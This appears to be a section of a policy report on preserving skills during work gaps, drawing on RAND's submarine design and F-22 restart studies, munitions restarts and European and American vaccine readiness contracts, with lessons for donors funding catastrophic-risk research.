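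The figures for productivity, attrition, hiring and labour costs came from the two shipyards, which stood to receive the money for keeping a core of designers. RAND checked them against data from other shipyards and tried more and less favourable values. Changing annual attrition by one percentage point, and productivity and the hiring rate by five points each, changed the best number of designers to keep at Electric Boat to 650 or 1,000. RAND warned that its cost estimates were not good enough for budgeting and were best used to compare policies.

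Some of the modelling choices favour one policy over the other. A shipyard in the simulation never hires ahead of the work, but a real one that knew the start date could let people go and begin rebuilding a year or two early, which might capture part of the saving for less money. On the other hand, RAND assumed that experienced people would stay in an unstable trade and recruits would keep joining it, however small the workforce became. If they would not, doing nothing would be worse than it appears in the simulation, and one or both shipyards might even have left the business.

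### Choosing whom to keep

Electric Boat had identified 639 technical skills that go into a nuclear submarine, which RAND grouped into 16 categories. RAND first divided the core among them in proportion to past work, which gave Electric Boat, for example, 110 naval architects and structural engineers, 25 specialists in acoustics and 10 in testing. It then listed reasons to depart from those proportions.

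The strongest reason to keep submarine designers on is that some of their skills are little practised elsewhere. The shipyards named 14 specialties that other ship design programmes do not use to the same degree, including silencing, pressure hulls and protection against shock. An engineer who studies the flow of water around surface ships has some relevant knowledge but would still have much to learn about submarines. A shipyard that loses such specialists cannot hire replacements from another industry, as it could for a general electrical engineer.

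How long a skill takes to learn matters for a similar reason. Nearly 40% of the 639 skills take at least five years of experience to develop. About 10% take ten years or more on the job and, according to RAND's detailed chapter, also require more than a bachelor's degree. Two of them, modelling turbulence and writing software to simulate the flow of fluids, require a doctorate. If the last expert in one of these skills leaves at the start of a seven-year gap, a replacement hired when the new design begins would not be fully trained until most of the design was finished.

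The most experienced people may retire before anyone needs them. About 65% of Electric Boat's engineering support staff were over 50, and only 16% of its testing engineers were 40 or under. RAND advised keeping a spread of ages in every category, so that older staff could lead the rebuilding and younger staff could still be there afterwards. It warned that union seniority rules might make it hard to keep the younger people.

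The core should also have the mix of skills needed for the next job rather than the last one. A submarine with electric drive, for instance, would need more electrical engineers and fewer mechanical ones. A shipyard should consider how many recruits it could find. The number of nuclear engineering programmes at US universities had fallen by about half in 30 years, and a revival of nuclear power would increase competition for their graduates.

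The Navy employed its own designers at Carderock, a research centre. Experts there estimated that a full submarine design would need 349 of its staff and that 170 could preserve the knowledge needed to rebuild. The proportion varied widely by subject. The experts wanted to keep 48 of the 73 people who work on hull shapes, propulsors and the flow of water, but only 4 of the 14 in ship design and integration. Keeping the group and its test facilities would cost about $55 million a year, and existing programmes covered only part of that. RAND recommended another $30 million to $35 million a year to cover the rest.

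Most suppliers seemed to need less help. RAND surveyed 58 firms that contribute to submarine design, and 32 of those that replied said they did a significant amount of it. Only one earned most of its revenue from design work, and three-quarters earned less than half from submarines. Two-thirds thought they could assemble a design team within a year. Work for other customers already kept these skills in use, so the Navy had little reason to pay to preserve them. But eight firms showed more than one sign of risk, and RAND recommended a closer look at the vulnerable ones.

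### Work for designers with nothing to design

Submarine designers can lose their design skills even while they stay employed. Both shipyards believed that people who spent more than a year supporting construction and existing submarines began to lose their proficiency for new designs. Support work mostly involves fixing problems in one system at a time, while a new design requires fitting every system into a single hull that the shipyard can build. RAND therefore did not count the support staff when it calculated how fast a shipyard could rebuild. It acknowledged that this might be too cautious, because a shipyard could rotate people between the two kinds of work.

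RAND looked for other ways to keep the core busy and found problems with all of them:

- Upgrades to the Virginia class would be useful, but upgrades rarely change the basic hull or the mechanical layout. When the Navy heavily modified one earlier submarine, the work brought Carderock's hull, mechanical and electrical specialists only $3 million to $5 million a year.
- Designs that nobody intends to build let architects try new ideas, and Germany pays for a new submarine design every six years. But such a study usually occupies only 25 to 50 people. They also never learn from construction or sea trials whether their ideas work, and may take less care over risk and cost.
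- Surface ships use many of the same skills, but the current projects were due to wind down during the gap, and the Navy had almost no new ones planned.
- Diesel submarines for export would exercise nearly everything except the nuclear skills. The market had few buyers and several established sellers, American designs would probably be too expensive, and the government might not allow the sale of sensitive technology.
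- A joint project with Britain could supply real work, provided that the two countries' schedules fitted together and they could agree on sharing secrets.

Upgrades and unbuilt designs would not test designers' ability to bring a whole submarine together, which the next project would need most. Similarly, a core group in a research field might keep a database up to date for years without having to build a new model or brief a government during a crisis.

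RAND preferred to keep the designers working by starting the next design in 2009 instead of 2014 and spreading it over 20 years. The first submarine would still arrive on the original date. The team would be about half as large at its peak and would stay near that size for longer. Electric Boat would need only 250 person-years of extra staffing, costing $50 million, before the new work took over. The total cost would be $2.9 billion, 17% less than a 15-year design with a core of designers kept on and 26% less than doing nothing. At Newport News the savings would be 22% and 44%.

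These savings assume that a slower design takes no more hours in total, but it could cost more. The Navy would pay for five more years of management, and officials would have more time to change their requirements. Some of the technology might be out of date before the first submarine went to sea. RAND calculated that the cheaper shipyard plan could need about half a billion dollars of extra design work before it cost as much as keeping a core. It advised the Navy to consider the early start seriously, and to pay for a core only if that looked too risky.

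A donor can sometimes do the same. If a field has a definite task, such as writing a set of national plans for food shortages, the donor could fund a small team to do it over ten years instead of a larger team that would finish in four and leave a core with little to do. The results would arrive later, which is a serious drawback if the disaster may come first.

### Britain's earlier gap

Britain had already been through a similar gap. Its designers finished most of their work on the Vanguard class of missile submarines in the late 1980s, and the programme for the Astute class of attack submarines did not start until 1992. Meanwhile, the Ministry of Defence was moving responsibility for design to private industry, and it let its own expertise decline until the mid-1990s. By 2005 the Astute programme was three years late and almost $2 billion over budget. The cost of the design work had grown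 by 112% and its schedule by 84%. At one point the shipyard stopped construction because the designers had not completed the necessary drawings, and Electric Boat sent people to help finish them.

According to RAND, the loss of expertise was thought to have played an important part in the Astute's problems, though there were several other reasons. The Astute case alone is not enough to establish how large that part was. America's Seawolf class had no gap before it, yet its design costs grew by 212% and its schedule by 107%. The Navy had split the design between two shipyards, which caused delays and extra cost. The later Virginia class, which Electric Boat designed with builders on the team from the beginning, overran by only 12% on both measures. How a government organises a project can evidently matter as much as keeping its designers at work.

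The Ministry of Defence asked for advice before the next gap. In its 2005 British study, RAND estimated that a design core would need about 200 people. Some specialties would need only a few, while marine engineering and systems engineering would need about two dozen each. RAND warned that the workforce at Barrow-in-Furness, the only British shipyard that builds nuclear submarines, could soon fall below that level. As in the American study, RAND concluded that the best way to keep these people was to start designing another submarine soon. Otherwise, the ministry could pay each year for upgrades, concept studies or joint work with the United States.

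Britain's figure of 200 people is the minimum that would preserve the expertise, much like the 170 at Carderock. The 800 at Electric Boat is the number that would make the whole process cheapest, including a rebuild to a strict timetable. A donor who wants only to stop a skill from dying out can therefore keep fewer people than one who also needs the field to grow quickly.

### What happened to the next American class

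The Navy did order the expected replacement for the Ohio class, the Columbia class. It bought the first one in the 2021 fiscal year, a year earlier than RAND had assumed, according to the purchase date in the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025). Ceder (2026) reported in *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines* that the Navy awarded that sum in July 2026 for five more Columbia-class submarines and nine of the Virginia class. The Columbia class shares the design of its missile compartment with Britain's new Dreadnought class, so the two countries did collaborate on part of the work.

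Gossrow (2026), in *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery*, reports that construction delays moved delivery of the first Columbia-class submarine from 2027 to 2028. In the spring of 2026, delivery was at risk of slipping beyond 2030 because the remaining work would have taken about four years at the pace of that time. The Navy and Electric Boat then raised wages, added round-the-clock shifts and worked more closely with suppliers. By November, the weekly rate of work was nearly 2.5 times the rate early in the year, and delivery in 2028 again looked possible.

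These delays do not show whether the Navy kept enough designers. Unfinished drawings can hold up a shipyard, as they did with the Astute, but 19FortyFive's *The U.S. Navy’s Columbia-Class Submarine Comeback Is Just Getting Started* attributes the earlier delays to problems in producing components. RAND's model covered design staff, not welders or parts. A proper test would compare the forecast with the number of designers Electric Boat kept after 2007 and the hours the Columbia design then took. Until someone does this, the savings of 10% and 36% remain simulation results, untested against the Columbia program.

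The Navy now faces another gap. RAND had expected work on a replacement for the Virginia class to begin around 2022, as the missile submarine's design wound down, so that designers could move from one to the other. But the Navy has postponed the start of construction on its next attack submarine from the mid-2030s to the early 2040s. It called the delay "a significant challenge to the submarine design industrial base", but said it would manage it (Washington Times, 2025). The Navy requested $622.8 million for research and development on the new submarine in the 2026 fiscal year, which could keep some designers at work. However, RAND's comparison covered the cost of only one gap, and an organisation whose orders are repeatedly delayed may have to pay to keep its core through several.

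## A fighter production line closed with its tools in storage

A documented shutdown costs less than keeping people on through a gap in work. The organisation stores the tools, drawings and recorded know-how that a restart would need, then closes the activity and lets most of the staff go. The US Air Force did this with the F-22 fighter when production ended at 187 aircraft. RAND estimated the cost of a restart before the line closed, and the Air Force made its own estimate about five years after the last aircraft left the factory. The two estimates show how the expected cost changed, but the actual cost is unknown because the line never reopened.

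### What earlier restarts cost

In *Reconstituting a Production Capability*, Birkler (1993) gathered data for RAND on 11 aircraft, helicopter and missile programmes. Manufacturers had stopped and restarted production in seven of them, and had at least considered restarting it in the others. Restarted lines delivered their first unit one or two years sooner than the original lines had, counting from the contract date. The first delivery of a large aircraft still took about three years, roughly as long as suppliers need to make the slowest parts.

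Restarts also took less labour. The one-time work of setting up the line took about 10% of the original hours. The first unit off the restarted line needed about half the production labour of the original first unit, 40% of the tooling labour and 20% of the engineering labour. The engineering and one-time figures are uncertain. The study's detailed results give an average of 29% for engineering, from only three cases. The 10% for one-time work comes from two aircraft, the C-5 transport and the S-3 submarine hunter, and the S-3 numbers are from a proposal, not an actual restart.

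The first aircraft from a restarted line tends to take less labour than the first of the original run, but much more than the last. Manufacturers track this labour with a learning curve, on which the labour per aircraft falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. In Birkler's sample, production labour fell by an average of 20% per doubling, so the second aircraft needs 80% of the labour of the first, the fourth needs 64%, and the hundredth about 23%. Restarted lines in the sample began at an average of 52% of the first original aircraft's labour, more than twice the figure for the hundredth. In 16 of 20 comparisons, the restarted line began no further along the original learning curve than the tenth unit. Restarted lines then improved more slowly, by about 12% with each doubling.

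The companies had therefore lost most of what their workers had learned through practice, even though they still had the design and often the tools. Some of the restarts also introduced a new model, which would have added work.

The length of the production gap had little effect on the labour needed per aircraft, but it did affect the one-time costs. Manufacturers at a RAND workshop agreed that a workforce's losses all occur within the first year or two. If research teams are similar, a donor has to decide whether to keep a core team before the group breaks up, because there may be little left to keep three years later.

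### What a documented shutdown preserves

Birkler calls a documented shutdown a "smart shutdown". Planners assume that essentially none of the current workers will be available for the restart, so the records must allow new workers to take over.

Birkler and the manufacturers listed about 40 things to preserve and classed 26 as necessary, including drawings, software source code, test procedures, inspection records, detailed build plans and lists of qualified suppliers. Of the 26, only the assembly tools, master gauges and unique machine tools cost much to store. Birkler also recommended filming the assembly work and interviewing key staff. Doing all this can cost less than getting rid of the tools under normal government rules. Rockwell, which built the B-1 bomber, spent about $10 million of its own money storing tools after the first version was cancelled, and estimated that this saved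 about $1 billion when the programme resumed.

Good records take a lot of work, however. At one large aerospace firm, a team of 50 to 75 people spent about 18 months preparing for a possible restart, and another 25 followed the last aircraft along the line. They noted every difference between the official plans and what workers did, filmed the critical steps and asked the workers what they would pass on to their successors. A research field could do something similar on a small scale. Before a team that models food supplies closes, for example, its members could record why they chose each data source, which results they distrust and which officials found the work useful. This would cost some months of salary, which a donor would have to pay before the final grant runs out.

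Even then, the stored drawings go out of date because engineers keep modifying aircraft that are in service. Where a restart is likely, Birkler suggested keeping 10 to 15 people to track the changes and update the drawings. The most thorough kind of documented shutdown therefore includes a small core team.

Birkler's data cannot show how well the checklist works, because the companies in the sample had done very little to prepare for a restart. They had other advantages. Lockheed, for instance, had kept making spare parts for the C-5 and the S-3 and maintaining the aircraft, so some of its people still knew them well. All the restarts also took place in an industry that was still busy. Birkler warned that a restart might be much less practical if a whole industry declined and "a generation of skilled workers is allowed to disperse".

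An aircraft company that closes one line can later hire people from other lines. But if the few donors who support food resilience all left at about the same time, its researchers would have to find jobs in other subjects, and a later donor would have no neighbouring teams to recruit from. Birkler's fairly encouraging figures would then be a poor guide to the cost of restarting a catastrophic-risk field like this one.

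### The options for the F-22

In 2008, as F-22 production neared its end, RAND compared four options for the Air Force. It later published the comparison in *Ending F-22A Production* (2010). Three of the options would deliver another 75 aircraft. Under continued production, the factories would keep building 20 a year. Under warm production, they would build only five a year for three years and then speed up again. Under the third option, the line would close for two years and then restart. The fourth option was to close the line permanently. The report gives costs in 2008 dollars.

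| Option | Aircraft | One-time costs of closing and restarting | Average cost per aircraft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued production | 75 | $79 million | $173 million | $13.0 billion |
| Warm production | 75 | $111 million | $213 million | $16.0 billion |
| Two-year closure and restart | 75 | $513 million | $227 million | $17.0 billion |
| Permanent shutdown | 0 | $79 million | – | $0.4 billion |

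About $330 million of the cost of permanent shutdown is support for the existing fleet, which the Air Force would have to pay for anyway. The closure itself costs only $79 million, and every option includes that sum because production ends eventually.

Closing the production line and restarting it costs $4 billion more than continuing production. Most of the difference comes from building the aircraft less efficiently. Excluding spares and other support, each aircraft costs $40 million more, or $3 billion for all 75, because the workforce has to relearn the job and production restarts at a low rate. One-time costs such as storing tools and rehiring add only about $430 million.

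RAND's closure option also includes a core of staff. Its central estimate allows $65 million to keep 100 people for the two years to maintain the programme's information systems and experience. That is about a twentieth of the roughly 2,000 workers the contractors would have to hire at restart. RAND also considered 50 and 150 people, but these numbers were assumptions, and it said that finding the right one would need a detailed study. Even a plan built around stored tools therefore needed some people, though the estimate does not show how much keeping them would save. RAND noted that leaving the tools under covers in the factory would appear to keep a production capability without preserving the knowledge or the skilled workforce.

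Warm production costs $1 billion less than closing and restarting, but only if the Air Force goes on to order all 75 aircraft. If it builds five a year for three years and then decides it wants no more, it will have spent about $3.2 billion on 15 aircraft, at the average price for that option. If those aircraft have no value to the Air Force, it has risked about $3 billion to save $1 billion, so warm production is the better choice only if the chance of a further order is above roughly three in four. If they are worth half of what they cost, the threshold is about 60%. If they are worth their full price, the Air Force loses nothing by keeping the line open.

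A longer wait makes warm production less attractive. Each additional year adds five aircraft and about $1 billion in costs, while a closed line costs little more than storage. Birkler roughly calculated that, for several kinds of weapon, the two options break even when the gap lasts one to two years. For example, reopening a closed tank factory would cost about $1 billion, as much as 20 months of production at the slowest practical rate of ten tanks a month at $5 million each.

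Building five fighters a year instead of 20 still means keeping a factory open. A research core has no such expense, so it costs a much smaller fraction of what the full field does. But a donor who funds work mainly to keep people occupied is like an air force buying aircraft it does not want.

### What went into storage and what could not

Congress wanted to keep open the possibility of restarting production, and in late 2009 it required a plan for preserving the tools. RAND prepared one, published as *Retaining F-22A Tooling* (2011). The government owned about 39,700 special tools for the F-22, from hand tools to the huge fixtures that hold sections of the aircraft in line. The Air Force was likely to need about 29,900 of them for spare parts and repairs, whether or not production restarted. Wrapping, packing and moving the other 9,800 would cost an extra $17 million, and keeping them would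 then cost $150,000 a year. Most of them would go into shipping containers, which can stand outdoors.

Storing the tools was a cheap way to keep the option of restarting production. The 9,800 tools had originally cost $194 million. If a restart would otherwise mean buying them again at that price, about a 10% chance of restarting would justify storing them for 20 years. Storage also kept the Air Force from throwing away tools it might need to repair damaged aircraft.

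The Air Force stored the tools. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design (2011) reported that workers were entering more than 30,000 of them in a database and packing them for Sierra Army Depot in California. *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program* (Gertler, 2013) confirmed that the assembly line had closed and its equipment was in storage.

Storing the tools did not preserve the factory space. Lockheed Martin needed its F-22 floor space in Fort Worth for a newer fighter, the F-35, and Boeing wanted its space near Seattle for other programmes. Boeing also owned three large machines that drilled the wings, which were near the end of their useful lives. Restarting production would require finding new buildings and persuading companies to buy new equipment.

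The suppliers were a harder problem. In RAND's earlier study, the main contractors thought that few of their suppliers would go out of business during a two-year gap, but that about a fifth were at high risk of a problem that could make them unavailable. The contractors had not let RAND ask the suppliers directly. The later study looked closely at five suppliers with unusual skills. One of them, GKN Chem-tronics, welded parts of the aircraft's body with an electron beam in a plant that had no other customer. The company estimated that re-establishing the process after a shutdown and getting it approved again would take four to five years. Another manufacturer could perhaps have taken over the welding, but it would also have needed time to qualify.

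Another supplier, a research reactor run by the University of California, Davis, used neutrons to look for hidden flaws in a titanium casting that holds part of the rudder mechanism. No other reactor in the United States had a test bay large enough for the part. Keeping the operators and inspectors for a year would cost about $300,000. Letting them go and retraining them later would cost about $175,000 but take 12 to 18 months. Keeping them would cost less only if the work resumed within about seven months. For a longer gap, the Air Force would have to decide whether avoiding the retraining delay was worth the extra cost. The reactor might also close if it found no other customers, leaving the retained staff with nothing to operate.

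To preserve the workers' knowledge, the contractors planned to compile "smartbooks" containing work instructions, shortcuts, films of difficult procedures and advice from production staff. RAND did not know whether these would help. They would capture more than earlier programmes had, but the F-22 was also more complicated than earlier aircraft. RAND therefore assumed the smartbooks would save nothing. A restart might have shown whether this was too pessimistic, but none took place.

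### From $307 million to $9.9 billion

In the 2011 study, RAND put the one-time cost of restarting production after a full closure at $307 million, with a range from $116 million to $507 million. The 75 aircraft would then cost another $17.4 billion.

In 2016 a House panel asked for a new study of the cost of another 194 F-22s, enough to reach the 381 that the Air Force had originally said it needed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force finished the study that year but kept it classified until Rogoway and Trevithick (2018), in *Here's The F-22 Production Restart Study The USAF Has Kept Secret*, published a copy they had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The study put start-up costs at $9.87 billion before the first aircraft was built.

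| One-time cost | RAND, 75 aircraft (2010 dollars) | Air Force, 194 aircraft (2016 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstalling or refurbishing tools | $74 million | $228 million |
| Requalifying suppliers, parts and materials | $134 million | $1,218 million |
| Redesigning four subsystems | none listed | $5,768 million |
| Other restart costs | $100 million | $1,156 million |
| Additional government costs | none listed | $1,498 million |
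| Total | $307 million | $9,869 million |

The second total is 32 times the first, and inflation between 2010 and 2016 explains very little of the difference. Nearly 60% of the Air Force's figure is for redesign, whereas RAND had assumed that the contractors would build the same aircraft again. By 2016, nobody was making the F-22's radar or engine, and the Air Force also expected to replace the software. The fourth subsystem was a placeholder for anything else that was obsolete. The Air Force also included its own costs, which RAND had left out.

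Without the redesign and the government costs, the Air Force's estimate falls to $2.6 billion, still more than eight times RAND's. The larger order may explain part of the gap. The later date probably explains some of it too, because RAND assumed a restart by 2016 at the latest and warned that more suppliers would leave the business over time. These effects cannot be separated using the published figures, so the difference between the two totals does not show how much the price of a single restart rose.

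Either estimate could also be wrong. RAND had few real restarts to learn from. The Air Force study cost only about $37,000 to produce, and it is not an independent check because it took much of its reasoning from RAND's 2011 report. Rogoway and Trevithick found the start-up costs suspiciously high and thought the conclusions had probably been settled in advance. The Air Force repeatedly worried in the study that new F-22s would compete with the F-35 for money, and it did not consider whether the F-35's parts and suppliers could make a restart cheaper. An organisation that has moved on to a new programme has a reason to find the old one expensive to revive. A donor that has moved its staff to AI safety could have a similar bias, so it would do well to have someone else estimate the cost of recalling them.

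About 95% of the tools were still available, and refurbishing them would have cost $228 million, compared with the roughly $1.6 billion that the government's tools and related materials had originally cost. Storing them would therefore have saved a good deal of money in a restart. But refurbishment would have made up only about 2% of the start-up cost. The rest would have gone to things outside storage that had changed or disappeared.

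In 2017 Air Force Secretary Heather Wilson estimated the initial work at $7 billion to $10 billion and each aircraft at about $200 million, and the service had no plans to go ahead, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Air Force has no plans to restart the F-22*. The Air Force had kept the ability to restart at very little cost, but using it had become too expensive. The $17 million could still have been worth spending, since an option can be worth buying even if the holder never uses it. But a donor who archives a field should expect the cost of reviving it to rise while the cost of storage stays low.

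### Missiles and shells

Ammunition plants stop and restart production lines more often than aircraft plants do, and their managers told Birkler what goes wrong. Machines break down after standing idle, even with regular maintenance. Suppliers close. Changes in safety rules can force a plant to move a whole line to another building. The written specifications may be wrong because earlier managers approved changes through waivers and never added them to the drawings. At one plant, none of the remaining staff had ever run the line for a 16-inch naval shell last made in the 1950s.

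Birkler also screened 115 weapons and found 35 plausible candidates for a future production restart. One was the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. Forces might use up large numbers in a war, and the United States had no substitute in production or planned.

The need came in 2022, when the United States and its allies sent thousands of Stingers to Ukraine. That April, Greg Hayes, then chief executive of the manufacturer, Raytheon Technologies, told investors that the Pentagon had not bought any for about 18 years. A small foreign order had kept some production going, but the company had little material left and the design was out of date. Some components were no longer on sale, and engineers would have to redesign electronics in the missile's seeker.

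In 2023 Wes Kremer, who ran Raytheon's missile business, told the news site Defense One that the company was taking old test equipment out of warehouses and bringing back retired employees in their seventies to teach new staff how to build the missile. He expected deliveries to take about 30 months, largely because the company needed time to set up the factory and train people. The stored equipment was useful, but the company still wanted people who had done the work, and it was fortunate that some were alive, well and willing to return. A donor could make such help more likely by keeping in touch with former researchers, at very little cost, but after 20 years many would be unable to help.

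Production grew faster where a manufacturer already had steady orders and had invested early. Lockheed Martin began enlarging its missile plant in Camden, Arkansas, in 2019, three years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It delivered about 500 of its newest interceptors for the Patriot air-defence system in 2024 and about 620 in 2025. The Patriot line also had a current design, trained workers and active suppliers, so comparing it with Stinger does not isolate the effect of early investment.

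Even active production lines can take years to expand. The US Army was buying about 14,000 standard 155-millimetre artillery shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It spent billions of dollars on new capacity and reached roughly 40,000 a month, but missed its goal of 100,000 a month by October 2025. The Army could draw on its stockpile while the factories expanded, but a research field cannot stockpile advice for a crisis nobody has foreseen.

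## Vaccine factories paid to stand ready

Governments cannot stockpile a vaccine against a virus that nobody has seen yet, so some pay factories to be ready to make one. This has given pandemic preparedness more experience of buying standby capacity than most catastrophic-risk fields have. The European Union has a network of reserved vaccine plants called EU FAB, and the United States has tried two other arrangements. In 2020 the US government called on one of its plants, with poor results.

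### How a readiness contract works

Under a readiness contract, a company continues to own and run its plant, and the buyer pays it a yearly fee. In return, the company promises to make a stated number of doses within a stated time if the buyer asks, and to put that order ahead of its other customers'. The buyer pays for the doses separately.

*Manufacturing capacities for pandemic preparedness* (Holmquist, 2022) sets out the steps for EU FAB. In normal times the companies use the reserved capacity for regular work, and the fee keeps them ready to switch. In a public health emergency, officials choose the vaccines they want, sign supply contracts and then activate the plants. The plants return to regular work when the crisis is over.

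If a plant has never made the chosen vaccine, the developer has to hand over the recipe, the starting materials and the quality tests, a process known as technology transfer. Staff then make trial batches until the product matches the developer's own, and regulators have to approve the site before anyone can use the doses. A plant with the right tanks can still be far from ready if its staff have not recently made anything similar or its licence has lapsed.

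A contract can guard against this by requiring test runs or by making sure the plant has other products to make in the meantime. HaDEA, the EU agency that manages the EU FAB contracts, announced the network in *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response* (2023). According to the announcement, the companies must keep their facilities up to date, train their staff and monitor their supply chains, stockpiling materials where necessary. The announcement does not mention test runs.

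The fee also has to be high enough to interest a company. The EU has been trying to offer makers of rarely used antibiotics a guaranteed yearly income if they keep the drugs on the market and deliver orders within 24 hours. None of the pilot schemes had led to an agreement with a producer by March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Review of the implementation of the operations of the Health Emergency Preparedness* (2025).

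### Europe's reserved capacity

Between 2014 and 2020, the EU's health budget set aside €5.4 million for crisis preparedness. After COVID-19 arrived, the Commission created a department for health emergencies, HERA, which set up EU FAB, a network of six vaccine plants in Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain. The network now costs about €160 million a year, and its operators have promised up to 325 million doses a year in total.

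The plants can make three types of vaccine, because nobody can know which type will work best against the next virus. An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making a piece of the virus, a vector vaccine uses a harmless virus to carry such instructions, and a protein vaccine contains the piece itself. HaDEA's *Contracts* gives the fees for the year beginning in June 2024.

| Contractor | Type of vaccine | Fee for one year | Share of total |
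|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | mRNA | €107.1 million | 67% |
| Bilthoven Biologicals | vector | €26.3 million | 16% |
| CZ Vaccines and Reig Jofre | protein | €17.6 million | 11% |
| HIPRA | protein | €9.0 million | 6% |

The total works out to about €0.49 a year for each of the 325 million reserved doses. If the EU keeps the network for the maximum of eight years at the same price, it will pay about €1.3 billion, or nearly €4 per reserved dose, before buying any vaccine. Some vaccines cost much more than that. HaDEA's *Area of action 1* also lists a purchase of 334,540 doses of mpox vaccine for €46 million, about €137 a dose.

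The break-even rule gives a rough idea of whether the fee is worth paying. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year of a pandemic in which the EU would activate the network. The network would then have to save more than €5.3 billion in such a pandemic, or about €16 for each reserved dose. Getting a dose months earlier in a severe pandemic is probably worth much more than €16. But if only half of the doses arrive on time, each of those has to be worth about €33.

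The saving also depends on what the companies would do without a contract. Pfizer already sells mRNA vaccines and would presumably make as many as it could in a pandemic. The EU may therefore be paying two-thirds of the money mainly for priority access to doses. That could matter a great deal to Europe, but it would add fewer than 325 million doses to the world's supply.

At least one contractor has promised only modest speed. Catalonia.Health's *Reig Jofre and Zendal appointed by the EU to ensure vaccine production* reports that CZ Vaccines, part of the Zendal group, and Reig Jofre have twelve months from activation to make and deliver their doses. CZ Vaccines makes the active ingredient in O Porriño, in north-western Spain, and Reig Jofre turns it into finished vaccine in Barcelona, so a problem at either site would delay production. In the COVID-19 pandemic, regulators authorised the first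 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. If officials had waited until then to activate such a contract, the last doses could have arrived nearly two years into the pandemic. HaDEA says EU FAB is meant to provide capacity early, before the industry has expanded its own production. To achieve that, officials would have to activate the plants before they knew which vaccine worked, or the companies would have to deliver well before their deadline.

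No emergency had tested the network by March 2025, when the European Commission reported that the EU had never activated its emergency powers for the supply of medical products. HERA runs regular exercises, but these test how well EU institutions and national governments work together, not whether a factory in Spain can switch to an unfamiliar vaccine. In December 2024, for example, officials spent two days working through a scenario in which bird flu spreads among people. HaDEA paid €156,000 for the exercise, about a thousandth of the yearly fee for EU FAB.

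In the European Commission's *HERA work plan for 2025* (2025), HERA said it intended to improve the network's readiness, focusing particularly on technology transfer. That is sensible, and it suggests that HERA did not consider the problem solved two years after the contracts began. The companies have promised 325 million doses, but outsiders have little basis for judging how many they could deliver.

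The network's first term ends in 2027, when the EU will have to decide whether to extend it. The EU is also cutting several programmes, including the health programme that pays for EU FAB, and the largest part of that cut falls in the same year. HERA has already said it will have to scale back some of its work. An unused network is easy to cut because nobody will notice its absence until the next pandemic.

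### The American centres

The United States had tried something similar a decade earlier. In 2012 its health department awarded contracts worth about $400 million for three Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing. Emergent BioSolutions ran one in Baltimore, the drug maker Novartis one in Holly Springs, North Carolina, and the Texas A&M University System the third. In a flu pandemic, each centre was supposed to make 50 million doses of vaccine within four months of receiving the virus strain. Between emergencies, the centres would help develop other medical products for the government.

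Emergent's share was about $163 million over an initial eight years, or about $0.41 a year for each promised dose. This is close to the European figure, although the American money went largely to building and equipping the plant.

In April 2020 an inspector from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted that the Baltimore plant was not making any products for distribution. About two months later, the government placed a $628 million order with Emergent, most of it to reserve capacity at the plant until the end of 2021. Officials already had doubts, and a review for Operation Warp Speed, the government's vaccine programme, warned that Emergent did not have enough trained staff and would need close monitoring.

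The plant made ingredients for two COVID-19 vaccines at the same time, one for Johnson & Johnson and one for AstraZeneca. Both vaccines used a virus as a vector, and AstraZeneca's virus contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. In March 2021 the public learned that the mistake had ruined as many as 15 million doses. FDA inspectors then found that Emergent had not properly trained its workers to prevent contamination. Production stopped in April, and the government moved AstraZeneca's work elsewhere and put Johnson & Johnson in charge of making its own vaccine at the plant.

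Production resumed in the summer, and the FDA allowed the use of some earlier batches. The government ended the contract that November. In May 2022, two House committees reported that poor quality control at Emergent had wasted nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine.

The plant's inexperience was probably one of several causes. Making two similar vaccines in one building would have been risky for any manufacturer, everyone was in a hurry, and Emergent's managers knew about some of the problems and did not fix them in time. But the plant had to hire and train many of its workers while scaling up, and it had never produced anything close to this volume. Eight years after the first contract, the government had a building and equipment, but not a workforce that had practised using them at full scale.

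The Texas centre did not help much early in the pandemic either. In July 2020 the government reserved capacity there for $265 million, mainly for Novavax's vaccine, but the FDA did not authorise that vaccine until July 2022. Even a well-run plant is of little use until it has an approved product to make. A research core could have a similar problem, for instance if it is ready to advise on emergency food production but no government has decided who would pay for the food.

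### A warm base for smallpox vaccine

Smallpox no longer exists outside laboratories, so there is almost no commercial market for the vaccine, and the American manufacturer stopped making it in the early 1980s. Two decades later, officials worried that terrorists might use the virus, so the US government paid a company called Acambis to develop a modern vaccine, which the FDA licensed in 2007.

To avoid losing the ability again, the government gave Acambis a ten-year contract in 2008, worth up to $425 million, to maintain a warm base, in which workers kept making a limited amount of vaccine that the government bought for its stockpile. Emergent took over the vaccine in 2017 and won another ten-year contract in 2019, worth about $2 billion. Both contracts paid for vaccine as well as readiness, so their values can't be directly compared with Europe's yearly fee per reserved dose.

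This arrangement avoided the main weakness of the Baltimore plant. Staff made the same product they would need to make in an emergency, under a licence that regulators kept checking, and the doses were useful even if no emergency came. The warm base has kept production going, but no smallpox attack has ever required the plant to expand quickly, so its ability to multiply output is unproven.

The closest thing to a test came in 2022, when mpox, a related disease, spread through many countries. The United States had a large stock of the Acambis vaccine but relied mainly on a newer one from the Danish company Bavarian Nordic. The older vaccine contains a live virus that can multiply in the body, so it is dangerous for people with weak immune systems, and it sometimes causes heart inflammation. A warm base preserves the ability to make one product, but a better one may exist by the time an emergency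 comes.

### Whether regular work and drills keep a plant ready

Supporters of reserved capacity can argue that Emergent's plant failed because it had too little to do. The Holly Springs centre offers some support for this, because it makes flu vaccine for the ordinary market every year, which keeps its staff, suppliers and licence current. A flu pandemic would require more of the same work, with a different strain. But there has been no flu pandemic since 2009, so the centre's full emergency capacity is also untested.

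EU FAB relies on the same principle. HIPRA, for instance, makes a COVID-19 vaccine entirely at its own plants in Girona, according to Germans Trias' *HIPRA receives European Commission approval for the commercialisation of its COVID-19 vaccine*. HIPRA has updated the vaccine for a new variant of the virus, which gave it useful practice in changing a product at short notice.

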